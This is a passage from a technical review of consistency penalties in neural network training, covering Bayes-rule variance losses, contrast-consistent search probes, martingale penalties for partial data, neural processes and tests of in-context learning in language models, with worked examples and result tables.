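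The learned likelihoods improved as well. The researchers measured the log density that the likelihood network assigned to new data, given the parameters that had generated them:

| Simulations | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 3.15 | 3.18 | 2.88 | 2.91 |
| With the penalty | 3.14 | 3.45 | 3.71 | 3.90 |

This is good evidence because a pair of networks can't raise its score by agreeing on a flat likelihood. But the network trained without the penalty did worse with 4,096 simulations than with 512. More data should not harm a well-trained network, so the penalty may have an advantage partly because the training procedure didn't suit the larger datasets.

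Schmitt and colleagues also report that, with 4,096 simulations, the average width of the 95% interval for the log marginal likelihood, ln p(x), fell from 10.21 to 1.14, which they interpret as a smaller approximation error. The interval is wide when different parameter values give different estimates of ln p(x) for the same data, and the variance loss penalizes that disagreement. A narrow interval therefore shows that training reduced that loss. The networks with a flat likelihood would have an interval of width zero, however far their estimate was from the true marginal likelihood.

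A harder test used a time-series model whose data are vectors of 160 numbers, with 2,048 simulations. The researchers compared the learned posteriors for 50 new datasets with reference posteriors from MCMC. The average discrepancy was 0.88 without the penalty. With the penalty, it fell as the number of parameter draws increased, from 0.78 with 5 draws to 0.75 with 10, 0.69 with 50 and 0.54 with 100. In the source-location problem, where the likelihood was known, more draws had brought no clear benefit.

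Schmitt and colleagues tested whether a poor likelihood network damages the posterior through the penalty. Using a model of oscillating gene activity with four parameters, they restricted the likelihood network to linear units so that it could not fit the data well. The posterior did not become substantially worse. However, the posterior network was still trained with its own log loss, and the test data resembled the simulations, so that loss alone already favoured a reasonable answer.

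These experiments applied the penalty to simulated data, for which both networks also had labels. Mishra and colleagues tried it on unlabeled data far from the simulations. In a normal model with ten parameters, the penalty clearly improved the posteriors even when a network estimated the likelihood, but the errors were larger than with the exact likelihood, especially in the posterior's standard deviation.

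They also trained networks to restore blurred images of the handwritten digit 0. They treated all 784 pixels of each image as unknown parameters, and networks estimated the prior, the likelihood and the posterior. They used 12,000 simulated pairs and applied the penalty to 400 other images. On randomly chosen test images, the restored digits were smoother and closer to the originals than without the penalty, and most of the uncertainty lay along the edges of the digit, where blurring removes the most information.

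### Comparing statistical models

The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, measures how strongly the data favour one over the other. Kucharský and colleagues compared four ways to train networks for this purpose:

| What the networks estimate | Needs a likelihood formula | Consistency penalty is strictly proper |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior over parameters | Yes | Yes |
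| The posterior and the likelihood | No | No |
| Each model's marginal likelihood, directly | No | No |
| The probability of each model given the data | No | No |

The last two methods leave out the parameters and can share a separate penalty. For a model M, Bayes' rule gives p(x) = p(M) p(x given M) / p(M given x), and the result must be the same for every model. The penalty is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio across models. Networks estimate both terms that depend on x, so here too the estimates can be consistent with each other but wrong.

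When networks estimate both the posterior and the likelihood, Kucharský and colleagues therefore block the penalty's gradient to the likelihood network, so that the penalty updates only the posterior network and the likelihood network learns from simulations alone. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by changing a good likelihood to fit a bad posterior. This danger is greatest on real data without labels, where no log loss directly opposes the change. With the gradient blocked, the learned likelihood acts like a fixed formula, and the penalty's only target for each dataset is again the posterior that the learned likelihood implies. For the same reason, they block the gradient to the network that estimates marginal likelihoods directly.

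Blocking the gradient stops the penalty from flattening the likelihood, but it also passes the likelihood's errors on to the posterior. In the normal example of the previous section, the prior is N(0, 1) and the likelihood is N(θ, 1), so simulations almost never produce an observation as large as x = 6. The true posterior at x = 6 is N(3, 0.5). If the likelihood network extrapolates badly and behaves like N(θ, 2) at this point, the penalty trains the posterior network towards N(2, 0.67), where the penalty is zero.

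In Kucharský and colleagues' normal model, the self-consistency penalty greatly improved estimates on data far from the simulations when the likelihood was known. With a learned likelihood, it did not consistently improve them. It helped more when the researchers varied the width of the prior during training, which exposed the likelihood network to a broader range of parameters and data.

In a second test, the networks estimated Bayes factors for whether two groups of measurements had the same mean. The researchers applied the penalty to 32 datasets shifted away from both models. The penalty improved the estimates based on learned likelihoods, mainly for test data with a similar shift, but these estimates remained slightly worse than those based on known likelihoods. The two methods that skip the parameters failed on shifted data with or without the penalty.

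The results were less favourable on real data. In one study, 17 people decided whether strings of letters were words, sometimes as fast as possible and sometimes as accurately as possible. The models differed in whether they assumed that people required more evidence before answering when the instructions stressed accuracy. Kucharský and colleagues compared the networks' marginal likelihoods with values from a slow but highly accurate sampling method. Applying the penalty to all 17 datasets gave almost perfect estimates when the likelihood was known, but brought no apparent improvement when it was learned. The two direct methods performed at chance even on simulated data, so the researchers left them out of the real-data comparisons.

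The other study compared four models of air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States. The penalty brought the estimates from learned likelihoods somewhat closer to the reference values, but large errors remained. Kucharský and colleagues describe the benefits without a likelihood formula as "limited and inconsistent".

Schmitt and colleagues had found more regular gains with learned likelihoods, probably because they tested on data from the simulator, where the likelihood network had relevant training. The studies also differ in whether the penalty updates the likelihood network, and no experiment separates the two explanations. Kucharský and colleagues favour an explanation based on coverage. They think the likelihood network must be accurate near the true posterior, which is hard to ensure because that posterior isn't known in advance.

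### Collapse without an anchor

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, show that a model trained with a consistency penalty alone can lose its accuracy. They studied MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. Rephrasing a yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray changed the model's answer in 14.6% of 158 cases. They trained small add-on weights to minimize the divergence between its answers to two wordings of the same question. This constraint is simpler than Bayes' rule, but a model can satisfy either one with uninformative answers. Within one pass through the training data, the model answered "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy had fallen to chance.

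The model had been 84.2% accurate before this training, so a good starting point didn't prevent the collapse. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner could drop the anchor loss after initial training because their likelihood was known, and a constant answer would have violated Bayes' rule. A comparison between two wordings includes no such fixed quantity to rule out a constant answer.

Adding a log loss on the correct answers prevented the collapse. The share of changed answers fell to 4.4%. Accuracy was 82.3%, and its difference from the original model's accuracy could easily be due to chance. On X-rays from a Spanish collection, changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. These comparisons are with the original model, so the labels alone may account for some of the improvement.

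A different remedy is to add a term that rules out the trivial solution. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did this in contrast-consistent search, a method for testing whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. They took questions such as "Are cats mammals?", appended "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and recorded the model's activations for each. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", to make the added word itself harder to detect. A small linear classifier, called a probe, then turned each activation into a probability that the statement was true.

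If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" copy and p⁻ for the "No" copy, the two should add up to one. The loss is

contrast-consistent loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the probe outputs 0.5 for everything. The second term raises the loss of that solution to 0.25 and favours confident answers. But the loss doesn't determine which answer is "yes", because reversing every answer leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test questions and reported the better one.

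Across five language models and ten datasets, the probes were 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias towards one label. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The method therefore often found something related to the truth. Burns and colleagues credited the loss, arguing that few other features would satisfy it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can make the loss zero. Suppose a property h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the loss vanish. A linear probe may be unable to compute a given property from the activations. The activations, the prompt and the optimizer determine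 which of the possible solutions training finds; the loss does not.

Farquhar and colleagues tested probes on a language model with 70 billion parameters, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' average accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, and many detected the added word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment, although they may only have detected whether the two opinion words in the prompt matched.

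A subtler version never gave Alice's opinion on the text. Its examples showed her identifying topics correctly except for companies, which she always mislabeled because she disliked capitalism. For texts about companies, almost half of the probes predicted Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared the probes with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and doesn't use the consistency loss. The two methods' predictions agreed far more often than those of independent methods with the same accuracy would. Burns and colleagues' success may therefore come more from the paired statements, which make truth a prominent difference, than from the consistency rule.

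### What the anchor loss must supply

Further consistency rules would exclude some trivial solutions, such as detecting "Banana". But Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist, because a language model can also represent other people's beliefs, which can be consistent too. Every joint distribution satisfies the laws of probability, so if a penalty is built only from those laws, the anchor loss determines which distribution the network learns.

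The anchor loss also has to cover the data that the penalty uses. In dual supervised learning it did, because the penalty used only labelled pairs. When the penalty uses unlabelled real data, the anchor may cover only simulated data, and the likelihood network has to extrapolate. Kucharský and colleagues suggest drawing parameters from the current posterior for the real data, simulating new data from them and retraining the likelihood network on the results. This would add labelled data near the real observations, provided that the simulator can produce data like them.

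Unlabeled observations can't replace those labels. The gardener could learn P(wet) = 0.41 from the ground alone, and a loss on P(wet) would exclude the reversed likelihood in the table, which implies 0.69. But a likelihood of 0.41 both with and without rain would still match P(rain) and P(wet). The gardener can learn that rain makes the ground wet only from days with a record of both the weather and the ground.

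## Agreement between predictions made with less and with more information

Even a network trained on complete records often has to predict before all the information has arrived. A hospital may want a patient's risk of sepsis from temperature and heart rate, and a new estimate once the laboratory results are back. The sum rule links these predictions. Until the results arrive, the current prediction must equal the average of the predictions that could follow, weighted by how likely each result is:

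prediction now = average of the predictions after the new information, given what is known now.

This identity is the martingale property. In the garden example, P(wet) is 0.41 because learning the weather will change it to 0.9 with probability 0.3 or to 0.2 with probability 0.7.

*Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (Gögl, Xing and Yau, 2026) describes a model that estimates a sepsis risk of 0.30 from vital signs alone. Suppose that 40% of patients with these vital signs have abnormal laboratory results. If the model then predicts 0.60 for abnormal results and 0.10 for normal ones, the average is 0.30 and the predictions are coherent. If it instead predicts 0.35 for normal results and still predicts 0.60 for abnormal ones, the average is 0.45, so an average rise of 0.15 is predictable before the tests are done. Gögl and colleagues interpret such a gap as an underestimate at the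 first stage, but the gap alone doesn't establish that, because the predictions after the tests could instead be too high.

### Why matching the two predictions is wrong

Many self-supervised methods, which train networks without labels, also compare two versions of the same input. For example, SimCLR and BYOL train a network to produce similar internal representations for two altered copies of an image. A similar loss on the sepsis predictions would penalize the average squared difference between the early prediction and the later ones, which is 0.4 × 0.30² + 0.6 × 0.20² = 0.06 for the coherent predictions. This loss reaches zero only if the network ignores the laboratory results.

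The martingale penalty averages the later predictions before taking the difference, so it is zero for the coherent predictions and 0.15² = 0.0225 for the incoherent ones. In general,

average squared difference = squared martingale residual + variance of the later predictions.

The variance term measures how much the new information changes the prediction. Matching the two predictions penalizes this variance, while the martingale penalty neither penalizes nor rewards it. A model that ignores the laboratory results satisfies the identity, as does one that gives every patient the same risk, so the martingale penalty still needs an anchor loss.

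### Filling in the missing values

Gögl and colleagues start with a complete record and hide part of it. An encoder turns the record into a representation, a list of numbers from which a second network, the prediction head, makes its prediction. The penalty needs the average prediction over everything the hidden values could have been, but the record contains only one set of values. A third network, the imputer, therefore fills in the gaps twice, with different random noise each time. Multiplying the two differences between the early prediction and the completed-record predictions estimates the squared residual without bias, provided that the two completions are independent draws from the right distribution. The total loss is

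prediction loss on the complete record + λ₁ × imputation error + λ₂ × martingale penalty.

The penalty makes the predictions coherent only relative to the imputer. If the imputer produced abnormal laboratory results for 20% of patients instead of 40%, the penalty would push the early prediction towards 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20.

The imputer in these experiments is also crude. It minimizes squared error, so it learns the average of the missing value, and it spreads its completions with noise whose size is fixed rather than learned from the data. For a test that is either normal (0) or abnormal (1), it would fill in values around 0.4, which no patient can have. A network that predicts a high risk only for values above 0.5 would return 0.10 for many of these completions, and its average prediction could fall far below 0.30.

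The penalty has two versions. The prediction-space version compares the outputs of the prediction head. For classification, the paper's formulas apply it to logits, the scores that the network converts to probabilities. But the martingale property holds for probabilities, not for logits. Averaging the log-odds of 0.60 and 0.10 with the weights above and converting back to a probability gives a risk of 0.24, so the penalty would pull the correct prediction of 0.30 downwards even with a perfect imputer.

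The latent-space version compares representations directly, without the prediction head, which makes it practical for images and for training without labels. Probability theory does not require the representation of a partial record to be the average of the representations of its completions. Gögl and colleagues describe this version as a surrogate that enforces coherence only for the information the encoder keeps.

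They also prove a bound that explains why the penalty could improve accuracy. The mean squared difference between the network's predictions on partial records and the best possible predictions is at most twice the average squared residual plus twice the corresponding error on complete records. A network that predicts well from complete records and is nearly coherent therefore also predicts well from partial ones. The bound uses the true distribution of the missing values, which the imputer only approximates.

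Another of their results shows how the penalty can do harm. Suppose y is the sum of two features and some noise, the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6, and a linear model drops the term for any missing feature. The best weights for complete records are 1 and 1. If the second feature is sometimes missing, a penalty with weight λ changes its weight to

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.36λ).

With λ = 10, the weights become 1.51 and 0.15. As λ grows, they approach 1.6 and 0, the best weights when the second feature is never observed, so the model becomes coherent by ignoring that feature. A network whose input shows which values are missing can avoid this trade-off by using different weights for partial and complete records. The encoders for tables and time series receive this information, but the image encoder receives only the masked pixels.

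### Results with hidden data

The experiments covered seven time-series and five tabular datasets, and two collections of small photographs. Gögl and colleagues hid data until 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% or 5% remained, with masks designed to remove the most informative parts first or most often. They trained a linear classifier on the representations of complete records and tested it on those of partial records. The accuracies below are averages over the five levels, for networks trained with class labels.

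| Data | Ordinary loss | Imputer without penalty | Best version with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sequences, cut short | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.419 |
| Handwritten characters | 0.153 | 0.156 | 0.391 |
| Spoken digits | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.401 |
| Stock prices | 0.564 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Bank customers | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| Credit applicants | 0.701 | 0.690 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.311 | 0.353 | 0.383 |
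| STL-10 photographs | 0.255 | 0.324 | 0.311 |

Some version of the penalty had the best score, or tied for it, on all twelve time-series and tabular datasets. On the simulated data, the gains were concentrated at the levels where the least data was visible. Gains without labels were smaller, at most 5% of the baseline's accuracy on the tabular datasets. This comparison slightly overstates the penalty's benefit because it picks the best of four versions after seeing the scores. On a road traffic dataset, for instance, the versions scored between 0.824 and 0.905, and the network without a penalty scored 0.859.

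The baseline is a bigger problem. The network in the first column was trained only on complete records, so its poor performance on partial ones is unsurprising. Where labels are available, the obvious alternative is to hide values and apply the ordinary log loss to the partial records as well. The paper does not include this comparison, although the log loss is strictly proper and its ideal solution is therefore coherent.

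The tabular versions of SimCLR and BYOL give a fairer test, because their losses already use partial records. Adding the penalty to SimCLR with an imputer raised accuracy on two tables, left it the same on one and lowered it on two. With BYOL, the penalty raised accuracy on four of the five tables. Most of these differences were under two percentage points, and the largest was about three.

The results for the simulated sequences suggest that the penalty can make a network ignore new information in practice too. The class depends mainly on the last five of sixteen time steps, which are the first to be removed when a sequence is cut short. Accuracy on partial sequences was on average 0.39 lower than on complete ones without the penalty, but only 0.02 lower with the latent-space penalty. Gögl and colleagues present the smaller drop as robustness. Average accuracy on partial sequences was 0.320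 without the penalty and 0.414 with it. If these figures and the drops describe the same classifiers, accuracy on complete sequences was about 0.71 without the penalty and about 0.43 with it. The penalized network would then be stable largely because it made little use of the final steps. The average score doesn't show this because it excludes complete sequences.

Calibration improved on the same data, with the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on partial sequences falling from 0.26 to 0.04. This helps someone who must act on partial data, but it doesn't show that the network updates its predictions properly when the rest arrives.

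Gögl and colleagues also tested the penalty on 17 groups of cancer patients whose records naturally lacked some kinds of molecular measurement. Survival predictions improved in 8 to 13 of the groups, depending on the version, compared with 6 for the imputer alone.

### Neural processes and their two conditions

A neural process predicts the values of an unknown function at new points from a context set of observed ones, such as the temperature in several towns from readings at a few weather stations. Abu Hamad and Rosenbaum (2025), in *Flow Matching Neural Processes*, set out two conditions that its predictions must meet to come from a single distribution over functions:

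- **Marginalization consistency.** Predicting two towns together and then summing over one must give the same answer as predicting the other alone.
- **Conditioning consistency.** Adding a town's temperature to the context must give the same answer as conditioning the joint prediction on that temperature.

The marginalization and conditioning conditions together imply the martingale property. Marginalization makes the prediction for one town equal to the joint prediction summed over the other town's temperatures. Conditioning makes each term of that sum equal to the probability of the other town's temperature times the prediction for the first town after observing that temperature.

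Different designs break different conditions:

| Model | How it predicts several points | Marginalization | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional neural process | Independently, given the context | Holds | Fails |
| Autoregressive transformer | One after another, in some order | Fails | Fails |
| Neural diffusion process | Jointly, with conditionals by division | Fails | Holds |
| Flow matching neural process | Jointly, for any context | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

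Abu Hamad and Rosenbaum point out that ordinary training still encourages both conditions because it draws each context and its targets at random from the same function.

*On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* proposes a measure of how far these networks violate the conditioning rule. Conditioning such a network's joint prediction on a new observation would leave its other predictions unchanged (see the first section). The paper therefore defines the gap as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the new observation in the context.

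The size of the gap follows from how the network reads its context. It encodes each of the n observations as a vector and averages them, so one more observation moves the average by

(new vector − old average) / (n + 1).

If the predicted mean is a linear function of this average and the variance is constant, the divergence is half the squared change in the mean, divided by the variance. When the vectors have length at most 1 and the other constants are 1, the divergence is at most 2 / (n + 1)², which is 0.02 nats for n = 9 observations and 0.0002 nats for n = 100. The paper proves that this bound is tight and that the same rate holds for smooth nonlinear networks whose predicted variance stays above a fixed minimum.

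But the gap is zero only if the network ignores the new observation, as the paper acknowledges, so even a perfectly coherent model has a gap. In the normal model from the section on known likelihoods, for example, θ has the prior N(0, 1) and each observation follows N(θ, 1). Exact Bayesian predictions from this model change by an average of 0.004 nats after the tenth observation and 0.00005 nats after the hundredth, which is the same 1/n² rate. The bound shows that each observation matters less as the context grows, which is true of almost any sensible learner.

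Exact Bayesian predictions have the martingale property, which means that the predicted mean does not change on average when the next observation is drawn from the current prediction. Any average change is therefore the incoherent part of the gap between predictions made with less and with more information. In the paper's worst case, all nine observations in the context are negative, the network encodes each as −1, and it predicts N(−1, 1) at every new point. Adding a positive observation, encoded as +1, moves the predicted mean to −0.8, which gives a gap of 0.2² / 2 = 0.02 nats. Under the network's own prediction, however, a new value is positive only 16% of the time, and negative values leave the mean unchanged. The predicted mean therefore moves on average from −1 to −0.968, a drift of about 0.0005 nats, or a fortieth of the gap.

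One question in the paper is whether a penalty on large shifts in the representation could reduce the gap. Such a penalty would discourage the network from learning from its context, while a penalty on the average drift would not.

### Testing language models on their own continuations

In in-context learning, a language model predicts from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian model gives every order the same probability. Its predictions then have the martingale property, which means that its prediction for the next example must equal its average prediction for a later one, taken over the examples it generates in between.

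*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates this with a drug trial in which results are available for 50 of 100 patients and a language model simulates the rest. If the model's average prediction changes as it simulates more patients, it has treated its own simulated results as evidence, which the paper calls "introspective hallucinations".

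Models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 were given the results of 50 tosses of a simulated coin, and most of them generated 25 or 100 more. The drift over the generated tosses was then compared with the range produced by an exact Bayesian model. Over 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range, although GPT-4 left it for two of the three coins. Over 100 tosses, models left the range more often. When given 100 numbers from a normal distribution and asked to generate 50 more, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

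A longer continuation is more likely to contain a mistake. If 1% of steps went wrong, 22% of 25-step continuations would contain a mistake, compared with 63% of 100-step ones, so Falck and colleagues concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and the violations may be larger or smaller in current ones.

The test requires a model that predicts its own future data. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026), which studies transformers that choose actions, notes that one of its models can't be tested directly because it doesn't make such predictions.

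Violating the martingale property doesn't necessarily ruin a model's uncertainty estimates. TabPFN, a tabular foundation model like those in the first section, also lacks this property. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (Nagler and Rügamer, 2025) therefore uses TabPFN only for the first prediction, then switches to a handcrafted update rule that has the property. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2025) uses TabPFN throughout. It extends each dataset many times with TabPFN's own predictions and records how much the fitted parameters vary between the extended datasets. The resulting uncertainty ranges contained the true parameters about as often as they should.

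*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models change their opinions predictably as they reason. A second model rated the belief expressed at the start and end of each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers fitted a line relating the change to the starting belief. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. For example, if 0.8 becomes 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1, the slope is 0.33. The researchers found this entrenchment in many models, and in forecasting, debates about values and reviews of scientific papers. In forecasting, higher slopes were associated with lower accuracy. However, the score misses a drift that is the same for every question, so the slope would be zero if every sepsis estimate rose by 0.15.

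### Training away the drift

Falck and colleagues suggested fine-tuning as a remedy, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried it in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all the previous answers in context. The probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the average distribution at a later step and the one at an earlier step. It treats the later distribution as fixed, so training adjusts only the earlier one.

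Training on questions from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, greatly reduced the drift on that benchmark and two others. Another remedy, which needs no training, is to add to the prompt a few "seed" answers that the model gave independently to the plain question. The table shows log loss and calibration error for Llama (lower is better for both).

| | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
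| Plain question | 5.49, 0.246 | 2.45, 0.125 | 3.04, 0.107 |
| Five seed answers, no training | 1.07, 0.128 | 0.76, 0.126 | 0.88, 0.197 |
| Five seed answers, with training | 1.27, 0.157 | 1.28, 0.085 | 0.79, 0.067 |

Accuracy was nearly the same in all three rows. Most of the improvement in log loss came from the seed answers, and training then made log loss worse on two of the three benchmarks. Calibration error improved on two and worsened on one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee good calibration. The loss doesn't use the correct answers, so if a model settles on a wrong answer, training teaches it to predict that answer from the start.

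## Estimating and weighting the penalty

The laws of probability determine when a network's answers are inconsistent, but not how much a given inconsistency should add to the training loss. Researchers have to choose a measure of inconsistency, estimate it from a limited number of forward passes and weight it against the anchor loss. A poor choice can make training favour an incoherent network, or a coherent one that fits the data badly.

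### Measuring a disagreement

Most of the penalties in the earlier sections use logarithms, so they measure relative error. If a network calculates the probability of a rare side effect in two ways and gets one in a million and two in a million, the squared difference is 10⁻¹², but the log difference is ln 2 = 0.69.

The martingale penalty compares a prediction with an average of later predictions. It can't easily use logarithms, because the average of the logarithms of several probabilities is not the logarithm of their average. When the penalty is applied to probabilities directly, it gives rare outcomes little weight. A risk of 0.001 that should be 0.002 adds 0.000001 to the loss, while the gap of 0.15 in the sepsis example adds 0.0225.

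The log-based measures also differ from one another. The garden example gave four order residuals, one for each combination of weather and ground. The first row below averages them using the rain-first probabilities as weights. In the second row, every ground-first probability is twice as large, so they add up to 2. A marginal network can make this kind of error because nothing forces its outputs to add up to 1.

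| | Average residual | Average squared residual | Variance of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answers | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Ground-first probabilities doubled | −0.673 | 0.492 | 0.039 |

In the first row, the average residual is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is about half the average squared residual, as it is whenever both sides are probability distributions and the residuals are small. After the doubling, the average residual is negative and no longer a divergence, so minimizing it would inflate the ground-first probabilities further. The squared residual reflects the error, but the variance doesn't change because doubling shifts every residual by the same constant. The variance is therefore the right measure when the constant is unknown, like ln p(x) in Bayes' rule, but not when the constant is itself the error.

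The squared residual also lets researchers choose how much each case counts. The KL divergence fixes the weights, since it averages over one of the two distributions. In the garden, rain with dry ground has the largest residual but a probability of only 0.03, so it contributes 13% of the probability-weighted average of squared residuals. If all four combinations counted equally, it would contribute half. Liu and colleagues chose the squared residual because it lets them fit the marginals on whatever data users will later ask about. They add that the two measures train a network in much the same way. If the samples come from the model and one side of the equation stays fixed, their gradients are equal up to a constant factor.

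Squaring the residuals can let a few large violations dominate the loss. One residual of 5 adds as much to the loss as 2,500 residuals of 0.1.

### Bias from averaging inside the square

Some residuals contain an average that the network can only estimate by sampling. In the martingale penalty, let u be the current prediction and m the true average of the later predictions, whose variance is σ². If v̄ is the average of n sampled later predictions, then

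u − v̄ = (u − m) + (m − v̄).

Squaring gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term is zero on average, because v̄ equals m on average, and the average of (m − v̄)² is σ²/n. Hence

expected squared difference = (u − m)² + σ²/n.

The estimate is too high by σ²/n, and this bias can reverse the ranking of two networks. In the sepsis example, the current prediction is 0.30 and abnormal laboratory results have a probability of 0.4. The coherent network predicts 0.60 after abnormal results and 0.10 after normal ones, while the incoherent network predicts 0.60 and 0.35.

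| Samples | Expected loss, coherent network | Expected loss, incoherent network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.0375 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| No sampling error | 0 | 0.0225 |

With one sample, the incoherent network has the lower loss. Because of the bias, the network can also lower its loss by relying less on the laboratory results, which reduces σ².

Gögl and colleagues remove the bias by drawing two independent samples, v₁ and v₂, and multiplying the differences instead of squaring one of them:

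estimate = (u − v₁)(u − v₂).

For independent quantities, the average of a product is the product of the averages. Each difference averages u − m, so the estimate averages exactly (u − m)². For the coherent network, the product is 0.09 when both sampled results are abnormal, 0.04 when both are normal and −0.06 when they differ. These cases have probabilities 0.16, 0.36 and 0.48, so the product averages zero.

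A single estimate is noisy and can be negative, as here. Its standard deviation for the coherent network is 0.06, almost three times the incoherent network's squared residual of 0.0225, so one estimate can't reliably distinguish the two networks. Training averages over many patients, however, and with 256 patients like this one the standard deviation of the average is about 0.004. With more than two samples per patient, averaging the product over all pairs reduces the noise further without bringing back the bias.

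Gögl and colleagues checked both estimators on simulated tabular data. They trained one set of models with the single-sample loss and another with the product, froze the models, and compared each estimate with a reference value based on 128 samples. The product came closer to the reference, especially when most of the features were missing, because the later predictions vary most in that case. This held for both the learned imputer and exact samples from the simulation. The test measured how accurate the estimates were, not whether the product leads to better predictions.

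Taking the logarithm of a sampled average introduces a bias that the product does not remove. With one sample for the coherent network, the logarithm averages 0.4 × ln 0.60 + 0.6 × ln 0.10 = −1.59, whereas ln 0.30 = −1.20. A log penalty would therefore have an average residual of 0.38, although the true residual is zero.

The marginalization penalty avoids the problem because each of its equations compares three network outputs, with no average inside the square. Sampling affects only which equations are checked during training. The variance loss for Bayes' rule can also be estimated without bias by dividing the sum of squared deviations from the mean by K − 1 for K draws. Dividing by K instead makes the estimate 10% too low on average when K = 10, which has the same effect as a slightly smaller penalty weight.

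### How many draws the variance loss needs

A variance estimated from ten draws is still imprecise. If the log ratios are roughly normal, the standard error of the estimate is about 47% of the true variance with 10 draws and 14% with 100. But each training step averages the estimates over a batch of datasets. With 10 draws and 32 datasets per batch, as in the two-peaked problem of Schmitt and colleagues, the error of the average falls to about 8% if the datasets have similar variances.

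Their results on low-dimensional problems fit this calculation. In the two-peaked problem, networks trained with 10, 100 and 500 draws all beat the network trained without the penalty, but using more than 10 draws did not noticeably improve the results. In the source-location problem, there was no clear trend across numbers of draws with 1,024 or more training simulations. With only 512, the discrepancy from the reference posterior was 0.53 for 10 draws, 0.42 for 100 and 0.40 for 500, with standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. Extra draws may therefore help when simulations are very scarce.

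For the time-series model with 160-dimensional data, however, the posteriors kept improving up to 100 draws, the largest number tested. That experiment also used a learned likelihood, so the cause could be the dimension of the data, errors in the likelihood network, or both. A likelihood network that is very wrong for a few parameter values would produce extreme log ratios that ten draws would often miss.

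### When the weight changes the answer

In the checkerboard experiment of Liu and colleagues, only the penalty stops the marginal network from inflating its outputs, so the penalty weight λ has a direct effect. The marginals matched with a weight of 10,000 but were off by a constant with a weight of 100.

The researchers found the reverse on real images. For handwritten digits, they trained the marginal and conditional networks together and computed the likelihood from the conditionals, which can't inflate it. Smaller weights gave faster convergence and a better fit, while large weights harmed the model. Training in two stages worked better still. It converged in 20 passes through the data, compared with 80 for joint training, and used less memory because only one network needed gradients at a time. If the 20 passes cover only the second stage, the reduction in total computation is smaller.

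The Ising model, whose target is an energy function, likewise did best across a wide range of small weights. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the order of learning explains this. The energy objective involves one output per configuration and is easier to fit than the many consistency equations. With a small weight, the networks would fit the energy first and then become consistent. The optimizer, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so even a small remaining penalty produces steps of normal size. With a large weight, the networks would become consistent before they had learned much about the target, and would then be less free to fit it.

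These findings appear to conflict with Mishra and colleagues' argument that when the likelihood is known, λ doesn't control a trade-off because the true posterior minimizes both losses. They regard λ as a way to stabilize training and recommend λ = 1 for problems with few parameters.

The argument describes the ideal optimum, which a finite network may be unable to reach. In the normal example from the section on known likelihoods, the true posterior has a mean of 1 when x = 2 and a mean of 3 when x = 6, with a variance of 1/2 in both cases. Imagine a network so limited that it must return the same answer, N(m, 1/2), for both observations. If the ordinary loss covers x = 2 and the variance loss covers x = 6, the total loss is, up to a constant,

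(m − 1)² + 2λ(m − 3)².

The best m is (1 + 6λ) / (1 + 2λ), which is 1.33 for λ = 0.1, 2.33 for λ = 1 and 2.90 for λ = 10. A network that could give separate answers would return 1 and 3 for every positive λ. Real networks fall between these two cases because they use the same weights for all observations but have many weights.

A limited number of simulations has a similar effect. The true posterior minimizes the ordinary loss averaged over infinitely many simulations, but a flexible network can get a lower loss on 500 particular simulations by memorizing their parameters. The variance loss uses the exact likelihood and discourages this overfitting, so a larger weight may improve the posterior estimate. Schmitt and colleagues used a weight of 1 for the two-peaked problem but only 0.01 for source location, although both have two parameters and a known likelihood.

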